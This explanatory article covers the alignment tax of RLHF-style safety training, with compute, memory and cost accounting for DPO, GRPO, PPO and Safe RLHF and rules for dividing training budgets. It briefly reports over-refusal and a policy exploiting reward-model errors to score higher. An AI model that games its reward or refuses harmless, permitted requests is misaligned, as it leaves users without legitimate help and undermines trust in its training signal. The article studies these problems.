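# The cost of RLHF-style safety training: how to measure it and how large a budget to allow

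## RLHF-style safety training and the idea of an alignment tax

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use RLHF and several methods derived from it to make models useful and to make them refuse harmful requests. Preference-based safety training uses these methods to train a model toward answers that people, or another model, judge safer.

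RLHF-style safety training takes computing time and paid labor. It can also make answers longer or slower, and leave a model worse at coding, translation or ordinary questions. Researchers call any of these drawbacks an alignment tax. Some published estimates of the tax are positive and others negative, largely because researchers have measured different kinds of training against different comparison models.

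### From raw text to a trained assistant

In pretraining, the developer runs hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The resulting base model continues text. Given a request, it may answer it or produce more requests like it, since web pages contain both. A request for help planning a bank robbery shares some vocabulary with a request for the rules of a children's board game about bank robbers, but pretraining does not aim to make the model refuse the first and fully answer the second.

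The later stages follow the pattern used for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this pattern. The first of these stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT) and the developer trains the model to imitate them. A contractor would answer the board game prompt with the rules and, if the developer wants refusals, the robbery prompt with a short, polite refusal.

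Next the model generates several answers to each prompt, and labelers rank them. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Labelers should rank a refusal above a compliant answer for the robbery prompt and below one for the game prompt. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the pairs contain considerable noise, which affects every later step that depends on them.

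The developer then trains a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Its training loss for each pair is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the answer that the labeler preferred, r_l the score of the other, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between the scores thus stands for the odds that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other. If a refusal of the robbery request scores 2 and a workable plan scores −1, the difference of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance that the labeler picks the refusal. (These scores are made up for illustration.)

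Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximize is:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy generates for it (a rollout), r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The policy is π, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL( π ‖ π₀ ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence.

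The objective has an exact solution, which shows the effect of β. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the fine-tuned model answers the robbery request with a plan 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, then with the scores above, the ideal policy refuses 83% of the time at β = 1 and 40% at β = 3. Actual training approaches this solution without reaching it.

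β should not be tiny, because the reward model is only an estimate of what labelers prefer. If it has mistakenly learned to score refusals highly wherever the word "robber" appears, optimization will exploit the error, and the policy will start to refuse the board game prompt too. Refusing a harmless request like this is called over-refusal. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic looked for this sort of reward-model exploitation by training two reward models on separate halves of their data and optimizing a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples the two models' scores diverged, with the one used for training scoring higher. The researchers also found that for much of training the gain in reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence,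 so twice the gain took about four times the divergence. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model, but it restrains the wanted change on the robbery prompt as well as the unwanted change on the board game prompt.

### PPO and its alternatives

Ouyang and colleagues optimized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small. PPO needs an additional network, the value model, to predict the expected reward so that the algorithm can identify better-than-average answers.

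Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another language model instead of human labelers to compare answers, usually according to written principles. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. This makes labeling cheaper, but the labeling model's mistakes carry over into the reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and, in its standard form, no rollouts during training. It inverts the exact solution above. Because rewards determine the best policy, the ratio π/π₀ implies a reward for each answer, and the developer can fit those implied rewards directly to the preference pairs.

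Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) still uses rollouts but has no value model. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This saves the memory and compute a value model would need but requires several rollouts per prompt.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then added a "midtraining" stage of 50 billion tokens of longer and better text. They fine-tuned the models on 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 (about 7%) concerned safety, and then applied DPO to 270,000 preference pairs, of which 26,000 (just under 10%) concerned safety. Most of the training after pretraining in such a pipeline serves other purposes, so the cost of RLHF is a poor stand-in for the cost of safety.

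### Helpfulness, harmlessness and the helpful-only model

Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the models for assistance with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to get the models to produce toxic language or help with harmful goals, such as planning a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful response, which then served as the one to avoid.

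The preferences conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other, tending to rank a good refusal below the plan. Training on a mixture of both datasets largely fixed this, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models.

Separate helpfulness and harmlessness data also let developers train a helpful-only model, which gets the same preference training for helpfulness but none for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that these models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on both. Helpful-only models are useful for measuring the alignment tax because they approximate the assistant without its safety training. A base model does not, because it also lacks the helpfulness training.

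Developers make helpful-only models in different ways, though. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for which the researchers removed safety-relevant queries and refusals from the post-training data and then rewarded the model for answering every query. That reward actively trains the model to comply, in addition to the removal of safety training, so a comparison with the ordinary GPT-4o would measure the effects of both.

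Safety training can also aim at safe output rather than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) presents such a method and evaluates it on benign, dual-use and malicious prompts. A question about how vault locks work would be dual-use, since a locksmith and a burglar might both ask it. The training moved answers into less severe categories of harm, an improvement that counting refusals would not measure.

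### Where the term came from

The idea of an alignment tax began in arguments about future AI systems, before anyone had measured it in a language model. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano as the first recorded use, and notes that he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Yudkowsky had made a related argument in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page that the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017. In the version on the Alignment Forum, he claims that a careful project to build an advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. He supports this mostly by analogy, to space probes that nobody can repair after launch and to NASA software written at a hundred times the usual cost per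 line. These analogies make the claim plausible for novel, high-stakes engineering, but they are weak evidence of how many benchmark points a chatbot loses when it is trained to refuse requests.

Yudkowsky defined the tax in terms of time, while Christiano defined it in terms of competence, as the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and the most capable AI available. When Christiano posted the talk as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax in a comment as "extra technical cost for safety", which is a still broader definition.

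In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the alignment tax of prompting rather than RLHF. They put 4,600 words of example conversations before each task and compared scores with and without them. On two coding tests, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, scores fell slightly at every model size. The researchers cautioned that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance.

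Mixed results for RLHF followed within months. Ouyang and colleagues found that their RLHF-trained models scored below GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and called this an alignment tax. Bai and colleagues found severe taxes in small models but "alignment bonuses" in their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models, which beat the raw models on tests without worked examples and matched them on tests with examples. These systems date from 2021 and 2022, and the figures are out of date. The term is still ambiguous. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry counts developer time, extra computing and lost performance, and warns that "tax" can mislead readers into thinking only of money.

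### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the InstructGPT team, sorted these meanings in a post entitled *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of ability relative to an unaligned baseline. If the unaligned model performs at level Z on some capability and the aligned model at a lower level Z′, there is a tax on that capability. The definition works one capability at a time, so a model can pay on translation and gain on following instructions. Leike also counts lost usefulness that benchmarks do not catch. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors and was harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Refusing the board game would be a performance tax in this sense, even if every test score stayed put. (He also proposes converting lost performance into the extra computing needed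 to win it back.)

Development taxes are the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing, and payment for human feedback. Leike's "pretty rough" guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. He thought most of this cost did not depend on model size, in which case the percentage would shrink as base models grew more expensive. The figure is one insider's estimate from the early years of RLHF, and it covers the whole alignment effort, including work on helpfulness.

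The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. The steps run in sequence and each needs debugging, so extra money does not remove the delay. The pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, getting a pretty good model took about three months, because his team could reuse code and data. He did not expect the saving to last, because developers would need new techniques once models did work that people struggle to evaluate.

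A developer can often reduce one form of alignment tax by increasing another. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of InstructGPT's lost test scores by adding a term to the objective that rewarded the model for continuing to predict pretraining text well, but this required extra computation in every training run. Reporting only the remaining loss in test scores would therefore understate the alignment tax.

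### Four questions for any claim about cost

A figure for the alignment tax therefore means little unless the reader knows what it is the cost of, what baseline it is measured against, what unit it is in, and how much safety improved in return. The answers for three of the studies above are as follows.

| | Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Bai and colleagues (2022) | Tice and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
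| Cost of what? | RLHF that put helpfulness first | RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness | Adding about 1% synthetic text about well-behaved AI to pretraining |
| Compared with what? | GPT-3 | Raw models of the same size | Models trained without that text |
| In which unit? | Scores on public language tests: several fell | Mean accuracy on language tests: down in small models, up in large ones | Average over seven capability tests: down by at most 4 percentage points |
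| For how much safety? | About 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect | Much less harmful answers, in crowdworkers' judgment | Misaligned choices down from 45% to 9% before post-training |

The answers explain much of the apparent disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to favor helpfulness during training, so the most cited early example of an alignment tax is mainly the capability lost by making a model follow instructions. Bai and colleagues compared capability against raw models, so gains from helpfulness training can hide any loss from harmlessness training. Their headline comparison for harmlessness was with a different model, one already trained to behave as if it had been given a prompt like Askell's. The "safety tax" of Tice and colleagues comes from a change in pretraining, since the models they compared had the same preference training. None of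 the three figures isolates the capability lost by training a helpful assistant to refuse requests like the bank robber's.

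## Counting the compute of preference training

The compute needed for preference training depends on how many models it uses, how large they are and how many tokens each one processes, so a developer can estimate it before training starts. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of real numbers. Converting FLOP into hours or money is harder, because the same number of operations can take a GPU (the kind of chip that does most of this work) one hour or ten.

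### Where 2N and 4N come from

To process one token, a model with N parameters multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. These are two operations per parameter, so a forward pass, which turns text into predictions, takes about 2N FLOP per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this is 14 billion FLOP.

Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the loss. Each layer requires two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. The first finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, so that the pass can continue to the layer below, and the second finds how the loss depends on the layer's own parameters. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations per token, and a full training step takes about 6N.

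These figures omit attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens, whose compute grows with the length of the text. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) includes it by adding about 2 × layers × width FLOP per token for every token in the sequence. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which are typical for 7 billion parameters, a 1,000-token sequence adds 0.26 billion FLOP per token to the 14 billion, or 2%. At 32,000 tokens, attention adds 60%. The 2N rule is therefore adequate for ordinary chat answers but substantially underestimates compute for models that reason at length before they answer.

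In a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, N should be the number of active parameters when counting FLOP and the total number when counting memory.

### The sum for each method

Supervised fine-tuning runs one model forward and backward, which takes 6N FLOPs per answer token. DPO does the same and also runs a forward pass through the frozen starting model, called the reference model, to get the probability it gives to each answer. The extra pass brings the total to 8N.

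GRPO first generates answers, which takes about 2N FLOPs per token with caching (storing intermediate results for earlier tokens). The reference model and the reward model then process each answer, which takes 2N apiece, and the update takes 6N, for a total of 12N. PPO adds a value model, which takes 2N to make a prediction for every token and 6N to train, bringing the total to 20N.

The table covers the case where all the models are the same size and the developer makes one update pass over each answer. The last column gives the memory for 7-billion-parameter models. The last row is a version of PPO with an explicit safety constraint.

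| Method | Generation | Reference model | Reward or cost models | Value models | Policy update | Total per answer token | Memory at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | – | – | 6N | 6N | 112 GB |
| DPO | – | 2N | – | – | 6N | 8N | 126 GB |
| GRPO | 2N | 2N | 2N | – | 6N | 12N | 140 GB |
| PPO | 2N | 2N | 2N | 8N | 6N | 20N | 252 GB |
| PPO with cost model and second value model | 2N | 2N | 4N | 16N | 6N | 30N | 378 GB |

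Besta and colleagues do not print these sums, but they can be derived from the terms listed for each method, with one inconsistency for DPO. Their compute table includes DPO's policy forward pass twice, once under scoring and once under training, which would give 10N, while their written formula includes it once, which gives 8N. An implementation needs only one pass, because the pass that computes the answer's probability also produces what the backward pass needs. Their analysis concerns how compute grows, so it does not depend on small constants like this one. The totals above are accurate to within perhaps 20%.

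The assumptions behind the table matter more than that. PPO often makes several update passes over each batch of answers. With k passes it takes 8N + 12N·k, so four passes take 56N. GRPO takes 6N + 6N·k, or 30N for four passes. GRPO's compute per prompt also grows with the number of answers in each group. With one pass, a group of four answers takes 48N for each token of answer length, against 20N for PPO with a single answer. GRPO therefore uses less compute per answer than PPO but can use more per prompt.

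The 8N figure for DPO excludes the compute used to obtain the preference pairs. If the developer generates both answers with the model itself and has an equal-sized model judge them, that adds 4N, for a total of 12N, the same as GRPO. Reusing a public dataset avoids this addition. Each pair contains two answers, so a DPO example takes 16N per token of answer length, about 2.7 times as much as a fine-tuning example. The developer can save compute by calculating the reference model's probabilities once and storing them, since neither that model nor the data changes. Some methods related to DPO, including ORPO and SimPO, use no reference model and need only 6N.

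The models also process the prompt. A 128-token prompt adds a third to the number of tokens processed for a 384-token answer. The table also excludes the compute for training the reward model and for the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in to recover InstructGPT's lost test scores. Each token of that text adds 6N.

Compute scales with the number of tokens, so training on a short refusal takes little of it. If a polite refusal of the bank robbery request runs to 40 tokens and a workable plan to 500, PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 5.6 trillion FLOP on the refusal and 70 trillion on the plan, not counting the prompt. As the policy learns to refuse, its rollouts on harmful prompts get shorter and the compute per prompt falls. If training teaches it to explain its refusals at length, the rollouts get longer and the compute per prompt rises.

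### What an explicit safety constraint adds

If one reward model covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, as in Anthropic's mixture of the two datasets, safety adds prompts but no new term to the sum. The number of added prompts determines how much of the training compute is due to safety.

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai, Xuehai Pan and colleagues proposed in 2023, separates the two aims. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a second scorer, the cost model, scores harm. Training then maximizes reward subject to a limit on the average cost. The usual way to do this is to maximize

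E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · ( E[ c(x, y) ] − d )

where c is the cost model's score, d is the limit and λ is a penalty weight (a Lagrange multiplier). When the average cost is above d, the algorithm raises λ, and harmful answers lose more reward. When it is below d, λ falls toward zero and helpfulness dominates. A robbery plan might have a high reward and a high cost, so it becomes less attractive as λ grows, while the rules of the board game have a low cost and keep their reward whatever λ is. Updating λ itself takes almost no computing, since it is one number.

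Besta and colleagues describe the cost model that Safe RLHF adds as one more assessment model. Reading each answer with it takes 2N, which raises PPO's total from 20N to 22N. If the cost also has its own value model, as the reward does in PPO, that adds another 8N, for a total of 30N and an overhead of 50% on ordinary PPO. GRPO would need only the cost model, which would raise its total from 12N to 14N, an overhead of 17%. The percentage overhead of a safety constraint therefore depends heavily on the algorithm it is added to.

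In return, the developer can set the limit on harm directly and find the λ needed to meet it. With a single reward model, the trade-off is implicit in the proportions of the training data.

### Memory

Memory often determines how many GPUs a project needs, regardless of the FLOP count. In a common set-up, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB when trained and 14 GB when frozen.

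DPO uses one trained model and one frozen model, which together need 126 GB of memory. PPO trains two models (the policy and the value model) and keeps two frozen (the reference and reward models), which takes 252 GB. Adding the cost model and second value model raises PPO's total to 378 GB. With 80 GB GPUs, DPO needs at least two, PPO four, and PPO with the two added models five.

The value models account for most of the difference. Besta and colleagues note that frozen models are also easier to handle, since a developer can store them at lower precision or run them on separate machines. Shrinking the value model helps far more, because one with 1.5 billion parameters takes 24 GB instead of 112 GB and cuts the PPO total from 252 GB to 164 GB.

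These sums cover only the models. Training must also store intermediate results for the backward pass, and generation needs a cache of what the model has computed for earlier tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter dimensions above, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token. Generating 512 answers together, each with 1,000 tokens of prompt and answer, would require a 268 GB cache, more than all four PPO models combined. Many recent models use a form of attention that stores less, but the cache still limits how many answers a GPU can generate at once.

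### Why FLOP, GPU-hours and elapsed time disagree

FLOP measure arithmetic. GPU-hours measure how long a project holds its GPUs, including idle time, and elapsed ("wall-clock") time is how long people wait for the result. Doubling the number of GPUs might halve the elapsed time and leave GPU-hours unchanged. If half of the GPUs sit idle instead, the elapsed time and FLOP stay the same but GPU-hours double.

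Converting arithmetic into GPU-hours requires knowing utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Utilization is low during generation because the model must finish each token before starting the next. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and read a little over 3 trillion bytes per second from its memory. To generate one token of one answer, the chip must read all 14 GB of a 7-billion-parameter model, which takes more than 4 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.014 milliseconds, so the chip achieves about 0.3% of its peak speed.

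Generating many answers together raises utilization, because the chip can read the parameters once per step for all of them. But it must also read every answer's cache at each step. With 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the caches total 52 GB, a step takes about 20 milliseconds, and utilization is still only around 7%. Training and scoring are much more efficient because the whole answer already exists, so the chip can process all its tokens in parallel.

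If utilization is 5% during generation and 40% in the other stages, generation takes 47% of PPO's time, even though it accounts for only a tenth of the FLOP. GRPO drops the value model, which reduces FLOP by 40% but time by only 24%, because generation, the slowest stage, takes as long as before. Generation therefore takes 62% of GRPO's time.

Answers also differ in length, so GPUs that have finished their answers may have to wait for one very long answer in the batch, and so may the reward model. Besta and colleagues describe ways around this, such as scoring finished answers while the long ones continue, or updating the policy on answers from a slightly older version of itself. They write that token-by-token decoding dominates elapsed time, but also that generation need not be the bottleneck of the whole system. These claims are compatible because the tokens within an answer must be generated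 in sequence, but a well-designed system keeps the other GPUs busy in the meantime.

### What published timings show

The best-known compute comparison between PPO and simpler methods is old. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO with three offline methods, none of which is DPO, by training models with 8 billion parameters on 100,000 samples. PPO took 730 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Conditional alignment, an offline method that shows the model each answer's reward score during training and asks for a high score afterwards, took 65 GPU-hours. The other two offline methods took 64 and 27.5. The offline methods' figures include generating and scoring their data.

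How much of this elevenfold gap is arithmetic? Conditional alignment needs at most about 10N per token (2N to generate, 2N to score and 6N to train), against 20N for PPO, so arithmetic explains a factor of about two. The rest is low utilization. If the samples averaged 1,000 tokens, which is an assumption, PPO ran at about 2% of the A100's peak and conditional alignment at about 11%. (A different average would change both percentages but not the ratio between them.)

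Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's higher GPU-hours to generating 100,000 answers and to dependencies between the models, which kept some machines waiting for others. They also acknowledge that their PPO system was not fully optimized and lacked asynchronous generation. Although the models were small, they spread PPO over 12 machines with eight GPUs each to expose problems that would arise with much larger models. If PPO occupied all 96 GPUs throughout, it took about 7.6 hours. The offline methods trained on 32 GPUs, so 65 GPU-hours would take about two hours. On these figures, PPO used 11 times as many GPU-hours but took less than 4 times as long.

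When GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10, the method that used the least compute, at 27.5 hours, averaged 6.05, below the fine-tuned baseline model's 6.45. Conditional alignment averaged 7.06 and PPO 7.02. All of these scores measure helpfulness, so they do not show which method improves safety with the least compute.

More recent timings are much closer together. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on two H100 GPUs. Each batch took 14.10 minutes with PPO, 12.85 with GRPO and 11.79 with iterated fine-tuning, in which the model generates four answers per prompt and trains on the best one. PPO took only 20% longer than iterated fine-tuning and 10% longer than GRPO.

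Generation was still the slowest stage of training in 2026. All of the methods in the newer comparison, including iterated fine-tuning, share that stage because they generate fresh answers during training, whereas the offline methods of 2023 could generate theirs in advance. The value model in the 2026 runs had 1.5 billion parameters, about a fifth of the policy's size, which removes most of the extra arithmetic that PPO requires. He and colleagues also capped answers at 256 tokens, which limited how long one answer could delay a batch. They do not analyze the change since 2023, but these design differences probably explain much of it. Better software and newer chips may explain some of the rest.

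The shared stages seem to take most of the time, since iterated fine-tuning took 84% as long as PPO despite having no value model and making only one update per batch. Scoring is another part of that shared time. In their AI-feedback experiments, the researchers used judges much larger than the policy, such as a 72-billion-parameter model. A judge that size uses 144 billion FLOP to read one answer token, slightly more than the entire 20N for a 7-billion-parameter policy, and needs more to write its verdict. If the judge ran on other hardware, the two-GPU figure omits its GPU-hours, although the minutes still include any wait for it.

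Minutes per batch are also a poor guide to the total compute needed to train a model, because a method with faster batches may need more of them. He and colleagues ran their reinforcement-learning methods for two passes over the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, but ran DPO and similar methods for five passes when those methods generated fresh answers.

### A 688-fold overhead that depends on one assumption

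Estimates in FLOP avoid the complications of hardware, but they can mislead too. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of training 7-billion-parameter models for safety. It estimates that DPO on a fixed dataset takes 2.0 times the FLOP of supervised fine-tuning, and that online DPO, which samples new answers during training, takes 688.3 times.

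The 2.0 counts the two answers in each pair but leaves out the reference model, which would raise the ratio to 2.7. The 688.3 needs a much larger correction. The researchers count 256 forward passes over a full-length sequence for each sampled answer. Under their formula, the model appears to reprocess all the earlier text for every new token. Generation software normally caches that work, so a whole answer takes roughly as much compute as one forward pass.

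The compute can be recounted from the reported numbers. A fine-tuning step uses as many FLOP as three forward passes, so 688.3 times as much is about 2,065 passes. Sampling eight answers at 256 passes each takes 2,048 of these, and scoring and updating the model take the other 17. With caching, the eight answers would take about 8 passes, bringing the total to 25, or about 8 times the compute of fine-tuning. The ratio would be higher in GPU-hours because generation uses the hardware poorly, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect a ratio in the hundreds.

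This matters because the online method was the safest in these tests. The researchers measured the share of unsafe answers to three sets of harmful prompts, according to two classifier models. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the average share was 28.0% after fine-tuning, 25.7% after ordinary DPO and 17.1% after online DPO. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters it was 22.4%, 10.8% and 4.8%. At 688 times the cost of fine-tuning, many developers would reject online training without a second look. At 8 times, halving the rate of unsafe answers might well be worth the expense. (The researchers' own cheaper method reached 5.9% on Qwen2.5 at 2.1 times the cost, but it stayed at 21.4% on Llama 2.)

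### What a cost report should include

A figure in GPU-hours should come with the type and number of chips, since an H100 can do roughly three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per hour as an A100. It should also include the utilization, preferably for generation and training separately. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the method needs a lot of compute or the system is badly optimized. A FLOP figure should come with the counting rules, above all whether generation uses a cache.

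Calculating either figure requires the size of every model involved (including any judge), the length of prompts and answers, the number of answers per prompt and the number of update passes. Average lengths are more useful than maximum ones, because a model that refuses in 40 tokens uses less compute than its 512-token limit suggests.

The final training run is only part of the work. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes and three Llama models with many combinations of learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and β, the strength of the pull toward the reference model. For the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale, which rates models by their wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. With that gap, the better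 model wins 84.5% of the time. DPO improved on the fine-tuned model by only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below where it had started.

Nor could the researchers reliably carry good settings from one model or dataset to another. The combination that was best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine they compared at 4 billion. A developer should therefore expect to tune again for each new model. Nine full DPO runs cost 72N per answer token, more than three PPO runs with a single update pass. Short trials reduce this considerably. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings already resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size. Running nine trials to that point and finishing only the most promising would cost about 3.4 full runs. (PPO needs tuning as well, so these runs are no argument for preferring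 it, and a fair comparison gives the baseline the same tuning effort.)

Evaluation also took a lot of compute. The DPO runs used 8,454 H100 GPU-hours and the evaluations used 3,395, or about 29% of the total. Mahadik and colleagues tested intermediate checkpoints as well as finished models and used two judges, which a developer with one model to release might not do. But their 11 benchmarks covered chat quality, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following, so a developer who also needs to measure harmful answers and over-refusal would have to run additional tests.

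## Which part of the training bill is due to safety

A FLOP count measures the compute used in a whole training run, but developers rarely carry out a run for safety alone. The same run may teach a model to solve equations, write code and refuse to help plan a bank robbery. The share due to safety therefore depends on the rule used to divide the compute among these purposes, and reasonable rules can give answers that differ more than fiftyfold.

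### From under 2% of pretraining to over 10%

The best-known figures are from 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues reported using 4.9 petaflop/s-days to fine-tune the largest InstructGPT model and 60 for its PPO stage, compared with 3,640 to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) The two stages added 1.8% to the pretraining compute. This includes the compute for the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in to protect test scores, but not for trial runs or for training the small reward model.

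Very little of that 1.8% went to training the model to refuse requests, which the researchers left to later work. They wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, so it might well have complied with a request to plan the bank robbery. The figure shows that turning GPT-3 into an assistant took little compute, but it is almost no help in estimating how much compute it takes to make an assistant safe.

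That figure is also out of date for post-training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its post-training budget was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. The aim was to improve capability, because the company believed open models did badly on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. It trained specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and agentic search but not safety, and used them to generate data for the final model. A final GRPO stage combined reasoning, tool use and "human alignment" in one run, partly because models trained on one skill after another tend to forget the earlier ones.

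*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training time instead. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 GPUs. Pretraining took 47 days and post-training took 9, or 19% as long. The nine days include repeated runs of each stage to find good settings, which InstructGPT's figures leave out. They exclude the further reinforcement learning that produced a later version, Olmo 3.1.

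A share of days or dollars will usually be higher than a share of FLOP, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation costs 2 to 4.5 times as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so a stage with 10% of pretraining's FLOP could cost 20–45% as much money. The rise since InstructGPT is real, but the three figures above should not be read as a single trend.

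### Three ways to divide a shared bill

Suppose that a developer spends $10 million on pretraining and $1 million on a single reinforcement-learning run with 100,000 prompts. Of these, 10,000 concern safety and the rest mathematics, coding and general help. Setting up and tuning the run costs $200,000 with or without the safety prompts. The other $800,000 grows in proportion to the tokens in the answers. The model reasons at length about ordinary prompts, so those answers average 2,000 tokens, while answers to the safety prompts average 400. (All these numbers are invented.)

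| Rule | Charge to safety | Share of the run | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the whole run | $1,000,000 | 100% | 10% |
| Charge by share of prompts | $100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| Charge the difference from the same run without safety prompts | $17,000 | 1.7% | 0.17% |

The difference is so small because the safety answers account for only 4 million of the run's 184 million tokens. Dropping them would save 2.2% of the $800,000 and none of the fixed cost.

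Charging the whole run to safety makes sense if the developer would have skipped the run were it not for safety, as with a separate round of refusal training. It also gives the total cost of turning a base model into a safe assistant. But it is a poor measure of the cost of safety when the run also trains other skills. If the safety, mathematics and coding teams each claimed the full cost of a $1 million run, their claims would total $3 million. Adding mathematics prompts would also raise the charge to safety. Under this rule, the published figures would imply that safety became more than five times as expensive relative to pretraining between InstructGPT and DeepSeek-V3.2, even though DeepSeek spent the money mainly on reasoning and tool use.

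Shares of the data add up to 100% across purposes, which makes them suitable for showing where the money went. Outsiders can also calculate them for any developer that publishes its datasets. But the shares depend on the unit used. In the example, safety makes up 10% of the prompts but 2.2% of the tokens, and the token share is closer to safety's share of the computation.

A developer deciding whether to include safety training needs the difference in cost between the full run and a run that would produce a helpful-only model, since that is the money at stake. This difference also fits the definition of overhead, which requires a named baseline, here the helpful-only run. However, this rule doesn't assign shared costs. Dropping all the other prompts instead of the safety prompts would save about $783,000, so the two differences add up to $800,000, and neither includes the $200,000 of set-up.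 The rule still works for deciding whether to include safety training, but it cannot divide a whole budget.

The difference is also not always the smallest of the three. The explicit safety constraint from the previous section can add 50% to PPO's FLOP for every answer token, including tokens in answers about algebra. In that case, removing the constraint would save a third of the run's FLOP, even if only one prompt in ten concerned safety.

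A developer can estimate the difference in compute from records of the tokens and GPU-hours spent on each kind of prompt, without training the second model. It does have to decide what the run without safety would look like. If it would replace the 10,000 safety prompts with coding prompts, the bill would be the same for both runs, and the safety-trained model would lack whatever coding skill those prompts would have added. A report should therefore state whether its baseline run is shorter or the same length with different data. Otherwise, developers will report the same tax in different terms, some as money and others as lost capability.

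For a mixed run, the report should give the difference as the main figure, with the share of tokens beside it for comparison with other developers. It should also include the full cost of the run as context, but not as the cost of safety.

### Safety's share of the data in open pipelines

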